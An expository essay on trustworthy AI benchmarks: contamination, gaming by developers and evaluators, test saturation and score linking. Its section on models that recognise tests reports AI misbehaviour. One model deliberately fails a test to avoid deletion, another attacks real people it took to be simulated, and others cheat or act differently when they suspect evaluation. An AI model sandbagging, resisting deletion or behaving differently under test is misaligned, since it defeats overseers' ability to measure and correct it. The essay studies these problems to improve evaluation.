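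A model that did clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K had therefore probably benefited from familiarity with GSM8K or similar material. The largest drops were about 8 per cent. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 per cent, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not just memorised answers.

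Memorisation seems to explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b assigned it the highest and lowest probabilities, yet their drops were similar. Another model had one of the largest drops although it assigned the wording a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it with a second model that passed on information about the solutions.

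In Xiao and Cheng's results for 47 public models from about the same period, the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. A buyer who only wanted to know which model was better could have trusted the original ranking. But a certificate states a value, and the original wording appeared to raise the GSM8K score of one model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, by about 16 points.

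The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* are newer and differ far more in how much of a test they recite. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96 per cent of the test and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 74 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for DeepSeek's model and 7 per cent for Tencent's. The researchers then marked every recited question wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lost less than 2 points each and MiMo lost 5. ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last.

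Marking those questions wrong is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The figures for ERNIE can be used to work out how it did on the questions it did not recite:

| Test | Questions recited (%) | Ordinary score (%) | Score with recited questions marked wrong (%) | Accuracy on the other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
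| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the other questions. It may have memorised those too without reciting them, or it may have been able to solve most of the test without memorised answers. We can't tell which from these figures, but we could by testing it on a fresh set of questions like GSM1k.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

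SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model must repair each bug, and the evaluator then runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 did not reliably solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. The solutions had also leaked. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems,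 and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Leaked answers help a model more when the tests are faulty. Some tests require a particular function name that the description never mentions, so a model that remembered the original fix would pass where a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which release of the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description did not. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

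OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added overall. GPT-5 also had the solutions when it questioned the other models and could have revealed them, although another model checked the strongest cases for this.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra argues that no coding leaderboard deserves trust without a published audit, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Such an audit would have exposed both the leaks and the broken tasks earlier.

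Newer coding tests show similar signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares models' scores on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with their scores on slightly altered versions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. These drops are weak evidence of leaked answers, because the altered tasks may be harder or the developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark's style.

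Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, provides more direct evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests that it had not seen during the task. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on one task. Researchers separately asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, and it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test used. It could have guessed some of these, since many music textbooks give ranges for the four voices. Guessing is a poorer explanation for an earlier finding that the model kept following a hidden rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it.

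### Keeping reference items out of training

A public body could test each model only on *dated items*, questions written after the model's training ended. Developers would have to truthfully report when training ended, including any later fine-tuning, and evaluators would have to block web searches. The method rules out exact copies in the training data, though a new question may still resemble old ones. It doesn't help with tests that are already old. In one set of results that Xiao and Cheng examined, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison.

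*Encrypted release* means publishing the questions in a password-protected file, which ordinary web crawlers can't read. OpenAI recommends it, and NIST suggests that benchmark makers consider sharing solutions only on request. Neither presents evidence of how much its approach reduces leaks. Encrypted release relies on developers not to unlock the file for training, and on every evaluator not to post the contents. Encryption also doesn't protect questions that evaluators send to a developer's computers, as Zhang and colleagues had to do with GSM1k. They kept a few problems in reserve in case the others leaked.

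Marker strings can prevent leaks as well as reveal them if developers search their training data for the string and delete every document that contains it. This takes little effort, and OpenAI recommends doing it strictly. But OpenAI has not tested how well the filter works either, and paraphrases and text written by other models will usually lack the string.

The evidence is strongest for *private twins*. A public body would write two matched sets of questions, publish one and keep the other private, much as MIDRC does with its medical images. The gap between a model's two scores would show roughly how much the public score was inflated. Developers would only have to provide access to the model. GSM1k served as a private twin of GSM8K and revealed drops in score that nobody could have measured with GSM8K alone. Its makers promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated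 open models reached 95 per cent, so that outsiders could eventually check the questions.

A twin has to be fairly large. With 500 questions in each set, the gap between scores of 68 and 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The public body would detect a score inflated by 8 points about three times in four, but would usually miss one inflated by 3 points. Each score on the private set also gives developers a little information about it, as with any hidden test.

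A legal duty not to train on reference items would be the most ambitious remedy, but no such law appears to exist. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU's AI Act already relies on benchmarks to judge the accuracy of high-risk systems and to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. A leak could therefore help an inaccurate system pass, or put a model in a stricter category than it deserves.

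A ban on verbatim copies would be easy to write, but it would be much harder to define which paraphrases count, or to hold a developer responsible for test questions that arrived in text written by another company's model. Inspectors would also need access to training data. It may be more practical to require developers to search their data for published reference items, report what they find and keep records for inspection. Spiesberger and colleagues were able to search one model's later training data by meaning, but the data from the first stage of training are far larger. Keller and colleagues list measuring the overlap between tests and training data as an open question, so lawmakers could not easily specify how thorough the search must be. There is no evidence yet on whether such a requirement would reduce leaks.

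## Gaming by developers, models and evaluators

Gaming occurs when someone changes their behaviour to get a better score, usually because the score brings a licence, a sale or publicity. This differs from the way web crawlers can unintentionally put test answers into a model's training data. European car makers gamed an official laboratory test for years, and researchers have measured how far its results drifted from what cars do on the road.

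### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Until 2017 the European Union measured a new car's carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions with the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Every manufacturer knew the pattern and could legally prepare for it, for example by fully charging the battery beforehand so that the engine did not have to.

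*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), from the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compares official figures with drivers' fuel records. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4 per cent more CO₂ on the road than their official figures, and cars registered in 2016 about 37 per cent more. If the official figure fell by 30 per cent while the gap grew by that much, emissions on the road would fall by only about 8 per cent. In 2009 the EU adopted limits on each manufacturer's average emissions. Because the limits counted only laboratory results, they gave manufacturers another reason to concentrate on the laboratory.

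Volkswagen went further and broke the law, over a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Software in its diesel cars used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when the car was being tested. During a test the car cleaned its exhaust properly, but on the road it could emit up to 40 times the US limit. In September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. Researchers had noticed the excess emissions when they drove the cars with portable instruments on board. More precise laboratory instruments would not have exposed the fraud, because the laboratory readings were correct.

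In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old cycle with a longer and faster one. According to drivers' records, the gap for cars approved under the new cycle was about 8 per cent in 2018. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and Díaz and colleagues analysed meter data from about 8 million of them. They found a gap of 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for 2023. The gap is smaller in drivers' records, at 11 to 12 per cent for the same years, but it is growing slowly in both sources.

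Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 were much worse, emitting about five times their official value, mainly because the official calculation assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. This can distort the market without any cheating, because a manufacturer can meet its target by selling more plug-in hybrids. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent.

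The EU added a test on public roads with a limit for nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants, but it had no such limit for CO₂ when CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported on the gap. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT told the site that the gap had grown much less in the United States, where independent testers had checked cars in use for many years. The EU now also requires national authorities to verify official CO₂ values by testing cars already on the road, as the European Commission explains.

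### The best of many submissions

An AI developer can get a flattering score by building several versions of a model, testing them all and publishing only the best result. It doesn't need to write software that detects when the model is being tested.

Suppose *k* versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance around the same true value with a standard deviation of σ. If F(x) is the probability that one version scores below x, the probability that all of them do is F(x)ᵏ, which shrinks as *k* grows. The best score therefore tends to rise with every version added. For normally distributed scores, the expected excess over the true value is:

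| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | Excess if σ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.8 |

The first ten versions a developer tests add more than the next ninety, so a rule that only bans testing hundreds of versions would not help much.

The best-documented case of gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and data on 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and that Google had 10 private versions on the site early in 2025. The site did not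 require developers to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

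Arena, which runs the site, replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. It called the spread of ratings in the simulation arbitrary and said the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to nothing as new visitors voted. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that a policy published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for. Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose.

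Much of this dispute is about σ. By the table, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a σ of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5. The margins of error on the identical copies, roughly ±21, imply a σ of about 11, probably because those copies had collected fewer votes. With that σ, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high. A larger σ is reasonable if the versions differ in quality, but then part of the gain is a real improvement.

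Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. After 3,000 lucky votes and 3,000 fresh ones, half of the excess remains. Arena said that if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. But the software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply had ignored the unpublished scores. If a company tests 27 versions and 26 do badly, buyers would learn something from those 26 scores.

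Collecting new votes can't correct for a model tuned to please voters. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the site in April 2025, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one people could download. Even an accurate certificate for the entered version would have been of little use to anyone who downloaded the public one.

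Singh and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of tuning by training a model on a fixed amount of data and increasing the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about ratings based on human votes. It is still good evidence that a developer can raise a score by imitating a test's style, even if the model has memorised none of the answers.

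### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many descriptions of tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before they are released. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had found that earlier models mentioned the possibility in 13 to 36 per cent of cases, but it used a different test, so the figures do not form a trend.

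A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite work in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition inside a model and found them in about 26 per cent of problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with users. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that when UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. An evaluator who only searched transcripts for such disclosures would miss most cases.

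Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that reasoning that mentioned a test made Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that such reasoning made models less likely to act covertly.

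*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. This comparison can't establish the cause, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and make the model careful. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) changed only whether the model was given a line saying it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was quick and used a single task, so it is only a hint that newer models respond more strongly.

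Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a model does something in settings that look like tests, and P_D is how often it does the same thing in settings that look like ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases, comfortably below a limit of 10 per cent. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent and the model is far over the limit.

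To find out whether a model behaves differently when tested, an evaluator has to compare its results in test-like settings with its results in use. A model that behaves badly in every test-like setting and never in use would score 50 per cent when averaged over an equal mix of the two, and so would a model that behaves badly half the time in both. More runs would make that average more precise but would not reveal the difference between the models.

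A model's belief that it is being tested weakens some conclusions more than others. If a model wrote a working attack during a test, it can write one, whatever it believed about the setting. A claim that it misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases is less secure, and a promise that the rate in use will stay below a limit may be false. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that had attacked real people during a UK AISI test, often after reasoning that the people were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.

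Evaluators have already withheld conclusions for this reason. Anthropic (2026) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no extreme misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026), another outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

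An evaluator could estimate the differential by giving the model the same tasks in two settings, one resembling a test and the other ordinary work. With 400 tasks in each setting, misbehaviour rates of 5 and 9 per cent would differ by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Detecting a difference in rare misbehaviour would require far more tasks. And if the model recognised both settings as tests, the two rates would match and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that there was no problem. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, so that they can check whether it recognises a test without saying so.

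A model's ability to recognise a test affects some public references more than others. Benchmarks of harmful behaviour are very vulnerable, particularly if they are well known. Tests of ability are safer, though a model could deliberately do badly on one. IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. A frozen reference model is hardly affected when an evaluator uses it to check a harness, because it should recognise the test in the public body's runs too.

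### Evaluators and the reference sample

The evaluator can also cheat on the reference check. It could give the reference model more time and attempts than a client's model, or write its software to detect the reference model's file and return the certified score, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests.

It could also repeat a failed check until it passes. If a faulty harness has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck, it has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A licensing office would need a record of every attempt, just as buyers need to know how many versions a developer tested.

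Clinical laboratories can also be tempted to game the samples that an outside body sends to check their work. US rules require a laboratory to test these samples the same way it tests patients' samples, so it may not run extra repeats unless it also does so for patients. Laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the deadline for reporting them. A laboratory that deliberately sends one of these samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year.

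An AI version of the first rule would require the evaluator to test the reference model and the client's model with the same code and the same limits on time, attempts and tools, except for differences it declares and explains. Software could compare the logs from the two tests. The evaluator could still tamper with its logs, so the licensing office would sometimes have to rerun the client's test itself.

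Results that are too close to the certified value can also be a warning. If an evaluator states its uncertainty accurately and its errors are normally distributed, about 38 per cent of its results should fall within half a standard deviation of that value. Ten independent checks would all fall that close only about once in 15,000 times. An inspector who saw this should suspect that the evaluator had copied the value or hidden its worse attempts, though it might only have overstated its uncertainty.

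### One official test or many weak ones

An official reference gives everyone more reason to cheat than an informal leaderboard does. A developer that misses first place on a leaderboard loses some publicity, but one that fails a licensing test may be unable to sell its product. If all evaluators use the same reference, a trick that works on it will work with every evaluator. Buyers would also trust a government test more than a leaderboard, so a false score would do more harm. The old European driving cycle for testing car emissions had all these weaknesses.

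But developers game unofficial tests too. Chatbot Arena had no legal force, and Meta still entered 27 versions. When there are many weak tests, a developer can also choose which result to advertise. If ten equally good benchmarks have independent errors, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, even if the developer tested only one version of its model. A single required test removes that choice. It also lets a public body spend its whole budget on protecting one test, and outside researchers concentrate on finding that test's faults. The ICCT could track the emissions gap over two decades partly because every car had an official figure to compare with its emissions on the road.

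The American comparison suggests that follow-up checks matter more than whether a test is official. The two markets differ in their cars and in much else, which could also explain the result, but the comparison fits the experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors, whose new rules included unannounced re-measurement. I expect one well-guarded reference to be harder to game than ten neglected ones, and an official reference that nobody checks against real use to be worse than either.

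### Rules against gaming

*Surprise items* make it harder to prepare for particular questions. A public body could draw new questions or wordings for each test, or choose the test date at random. This would work well against a developer that had tuned its model to a fixed set of prompts. It would work less well if the developer had tuned the model to a general style of question, and would do little against a model that recognises tests of all kinds.

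*Registration* deals with selective reporting. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Developers legitimately need to try out unfinished models, but a public body could give them a separate practice set for this. For the certificate, the developer would name one version in advance and the public body would test it on fresh questions, so the new score would not benefit from the luck that helped to select that version. Registration can't work for a published benchmark, because a developer can run it privately as many times as it likes.

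The certificate should also identify the exact version tested. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard matched the one being sold. To verify the match, an inspector could buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat part of the test, much as the EU checks cars already in use.

*Comparison with behaviour in use* can reveal a gap whatever its cause. The fuel meters in cars now do this. For AI, a developer could let an auditor examine a random sample of real sessions, with personal details removed, and count how often the model leaked data or ignored an instruction. If the certificate gave a rate of 1 per cent and the sample showed 3 per cent, the certificate would be misleading, even if nobody knew whether the model had recognised the test. Auditors would need to define a leak the same way in the test and in use. The method comes too late for harms that a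 regulator wants to prevent before release, and a sample of ordinary sessions would probably contain no catastrophes.

*Penalties* have to allow for the chance of getting away with it. If a developer cares only about money and would gain $10 million from a false score, with a 5 per cent chance of detection, a fine must exceed $200 million to deter it. Better detection reduces the fine needed, to $20 million if the chance is 50 per cent. Fines can influence developers and evaluators, but not a model that behaves differently in tests. They also usually require proof that someone broke a rule, whereas much of the gap in car emissions arose within the rules.

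The EU has therefore considered a correction that requires no proof of cheating. EU law requires the European Commission to assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's emissions performance from 2030 to stop the gap between official and real-world emissions from growing. Díaz and colleagues want it to lower a manufacturer's future targets in proportion to its excess emissions, and think it could start in 2027. An AI licensing office could similarly tighten the limit for a developer whose models repeatedly misbehave more in use than in tests. Such corrections are politically fragile because they cost manufacturers money. For plug-in hybrids, the EU made one correction to the official calculation in 2025 and planned another for 2027, but electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament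 would suspend future corrections.

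## Replacing a test that has become too easy

Even if a test stays secret and every developer takes it honestly, it will eventually become too easy because AI models keep improving. Researchers call a test *saturated* once the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish between them. A public body then needs a harder test and a way to compare the new scores with the certificates it issued for the old test.

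### How quickly tests expire

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that Epoch AI maintains. Its hardest part, Tier 4, includes problems that would take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had yet solved, according to an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). It scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the tier, solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

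Leaks probably don't explain this. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch AI held back, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the held-back ones.

Repairs to the test may explain part of the rise. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed 7 more. If all 19 faults had made the expected answer unobtainable, the highest possible score on the original test would have been 31 out of 50. GPT-5.4 Pro, which answered 18 correctly, would then have solved nearly 60 per cent of the sound problems. The scores of 38 and 97.6 per cent are therefore not directly comparable, although both versions of the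 test have the same name.

Hacking tests have become outdated even faster. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. The same model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at the attack, which would take a human about 20 hours.

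AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into it in every completed run. Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

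NIST's cholesterol serum has a service life of about 17 years, whereas Tier 4 lasted 14 months and Zero Energy did not outlast its first use. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warns that tests intended to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. How long an AI test lasts depends on models that nobody has built yet, so a public body could not print a reliable expiry date on the certificate.

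It may be unclear whether a test has expired, because scores can depend on the harness used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, got 62.7 per cent with its own standard harness, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test is saturated with one harness but still useful with the other, so a public body would have to judge saturation using the harness named in its certificate.

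### What a saturated test can still do

A saturated AI test can still serve as a minimum requirement, as NIST's test vectors do for encryption programs. Correct programs get full marks on the vectors, and buyers still insist on a pass because faulty programs fail. A hospital might similarly require any model it installs to score at least 95 per cent on 500 simple questions about drug doses. A weak model would fail, as would a good one that the supplier had damaged while compressing it to run on cheaper chips. Evaluators could also keep using the test to check their harnesses with an older frozen model.

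The hospital could not use those 500 questions to choose the best of five models that passed. If two models' true accuracies are 98 and 99 per cent, the difference between their measured scores has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the true difference of one point. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse, because the highest scores may then go to models that have memorised the mistakes.

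A high score on a saturated test of a dangerous ability sets a lower limit on what the model can do. A model that completes The Last Ones can attack a small, weakly defended network, but the result does not show how much more it can do. AISI wrote in April that environments without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models.

An organiser can sometimes keep a test useful for longer by measuring something besides success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time they finished a run, so an organiser can't rank them by success rate. But Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A certificate could report cost, though cost is a different measurand from success and depends partly on what the developer charges.

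### How a unit survives its own standard

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long replaced references without changing the units they define. It maintains standards for vaccines, hormones and other biological products that laboratories can't fully describe by weight. An international unit for one of these products is usually the activity in a stated fraction of a particular stock of material. When that stock runs low, WHO has to assign the unit to a new one.

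The classic example is insulin, which early manufacturers extracted from animal pancreases. A milligram from one batch could lower blood sugar far more than a milligram from another. In 1925 the League of Nations' health organisation, whose work the WHO later took over, adopted one dry powder as the international standard and defined the unit as the activity of an eighth of a milligram of that powder.

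By 1935 chemists could make much purer, crystalline insulin, and a batch of it replaced the powder. Laboratories first compared the two materials in animals and found that a milligram of the new one did as much as 2.75 milligrams of the old, so the new standard had 22 units per milligram instead of 8. The unit stayed the same size, so a diabetic who needed 20 units a day still needed 20. Further replacements followed in 1952, at 24.5 units per milligram, and in 1958, at 24.0.

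Today, before the stock of a standard runs out, laboratories in several countries assay coded samples of the old standard and the candidate replacement side by side. The organisers calculate the candidate's activity relative to the old standard, and a WHO expert committee decides whether to adopt the result. Testing both materials in the same assay cancels most of the day-to-day variation in animals, chemicals and instruments.

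Some error always remains, and it can build up because laboratories measure each new standard against the last one, not the first. If each comparison has an independent standard error of 2 per cent, the unit's standard error relative to the original is about 6 per cent after nine replacements (2 × √9). If every comparison errs by 2 per cent in the same direction, the unit moves by almost 20 per cent.

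A user would not see this drift on the label. The WHO normally states a new standard's value without the uncertainty from comparing it with its predecessor, because the new standard now defines the unit. Laboratories can check for drift only if somebody has kept sealed samples of the earlier standards. Insulin no longer has this problem, because chemists can now weigh pure human insulin, and pharmacopoeias equate one unit with 0.0347 milligrams. AI evaluators have no equivalent physical measurement, so they would have to keep comparing each new test with an old one.

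### Linking two tests through shared questions

*Linking* means placing scores from an old and a new test on one scale. Exam boards often do it with the *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. This is the simplest version of the model that NIST fitted to language-model benchmarks:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the ability of the model under test and b is the difficulty of the question. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher, 88 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at three. Only the difference between θ and b affects P, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and someone has to choose it. In the example below, all the questions on the old test have a difficulty of zero.

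Suppose a public body writes a new test and includes 100 questions from the old one. Model X answers 88 per cent of the shared questions correctly, so its ability is 2. It answers 50 per cent of the new questions correctly, so their difficulty is also 2. A year later Model Y, which never took the old test, answers 73 per cent of the new questions correctly, so its ability is one unit above their difficulty, or 3. It would therefore have scored about 95 per cent on the old test.

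Now suppose that half of the shared questions had leaked into Model X's training data. X gets all of those right and 88 per cent of the others, or 94 per cent overall, which corresponds to an ability of 2.75. It still gets 50 per cent on the new questions, so the public body concludes that their difficulty is 2.75. When Model Y gets 73 per cent on those questions a year later, its estimated ability is 3.75.

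The leak makes the new questions look harder than they are, so models that take the new test get too much credit for answering them. Model Y gains 0.75 units even though the leak did not involve it, and so does every other model, even one whose developer removed all test material from the training data. If this happened at four replacements in a row, the scale would shift by 3 units, the difference between a score of 50 per cent and one of 95 per cent.

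Exam boards look for shared questions that have become easier relative to the rest, and drop them from the link. That would work here if only some of the questions had leaked and the public body could tell which ones, but not if all of them had leaked to a similar extent. Shared questions are also more likely to leak than others, because they stay in use for two generations of the test.

### Linking through frozen models

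A public body can avoid using any of the same questions in both tests by running the same models on each. This is closer to the WHO's method, which puts both references through the same procedure side by side. If the models' weights are frozen, they can't be trained on questions that leak after the old test is run and before the new one is.

In the same example, a frozen model with an ability of 0 gets 50 per cent on the old test. When the public body runs it on the new questions, the model gets 12 per cent, so the new questions have a difficulty of 2. Model Y's score of 73 per cent on the new questions again gives an ability of 3. It no longer matters whether Model X or anyone else has seen the old questions.

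It matters whether the frozen model saw the old test's questions before it was frozen. Memorised answers do no harm in a harness check, but in linking they raise the model's score on the old test and not on the new one. A frozen model that had memorised half of the old test would score 75 per cent on it instead of 50, and the new questions would appear to have a difficulty of 3.1.

| How the public body links the tests | Apparent difficulty of new questions | Model Y's estimated ability | Model Y's implied score on the old test |
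|---|---|---|---|
| Shared questions, no leak | 2.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Shared questions, half of them leaked to Model X | 2.75 | 3.75 | 98% |
| Frozen model that saw neither test | 2.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Frozen model that had memorised half of the old test | 3.1 | 4.1 | 98% |

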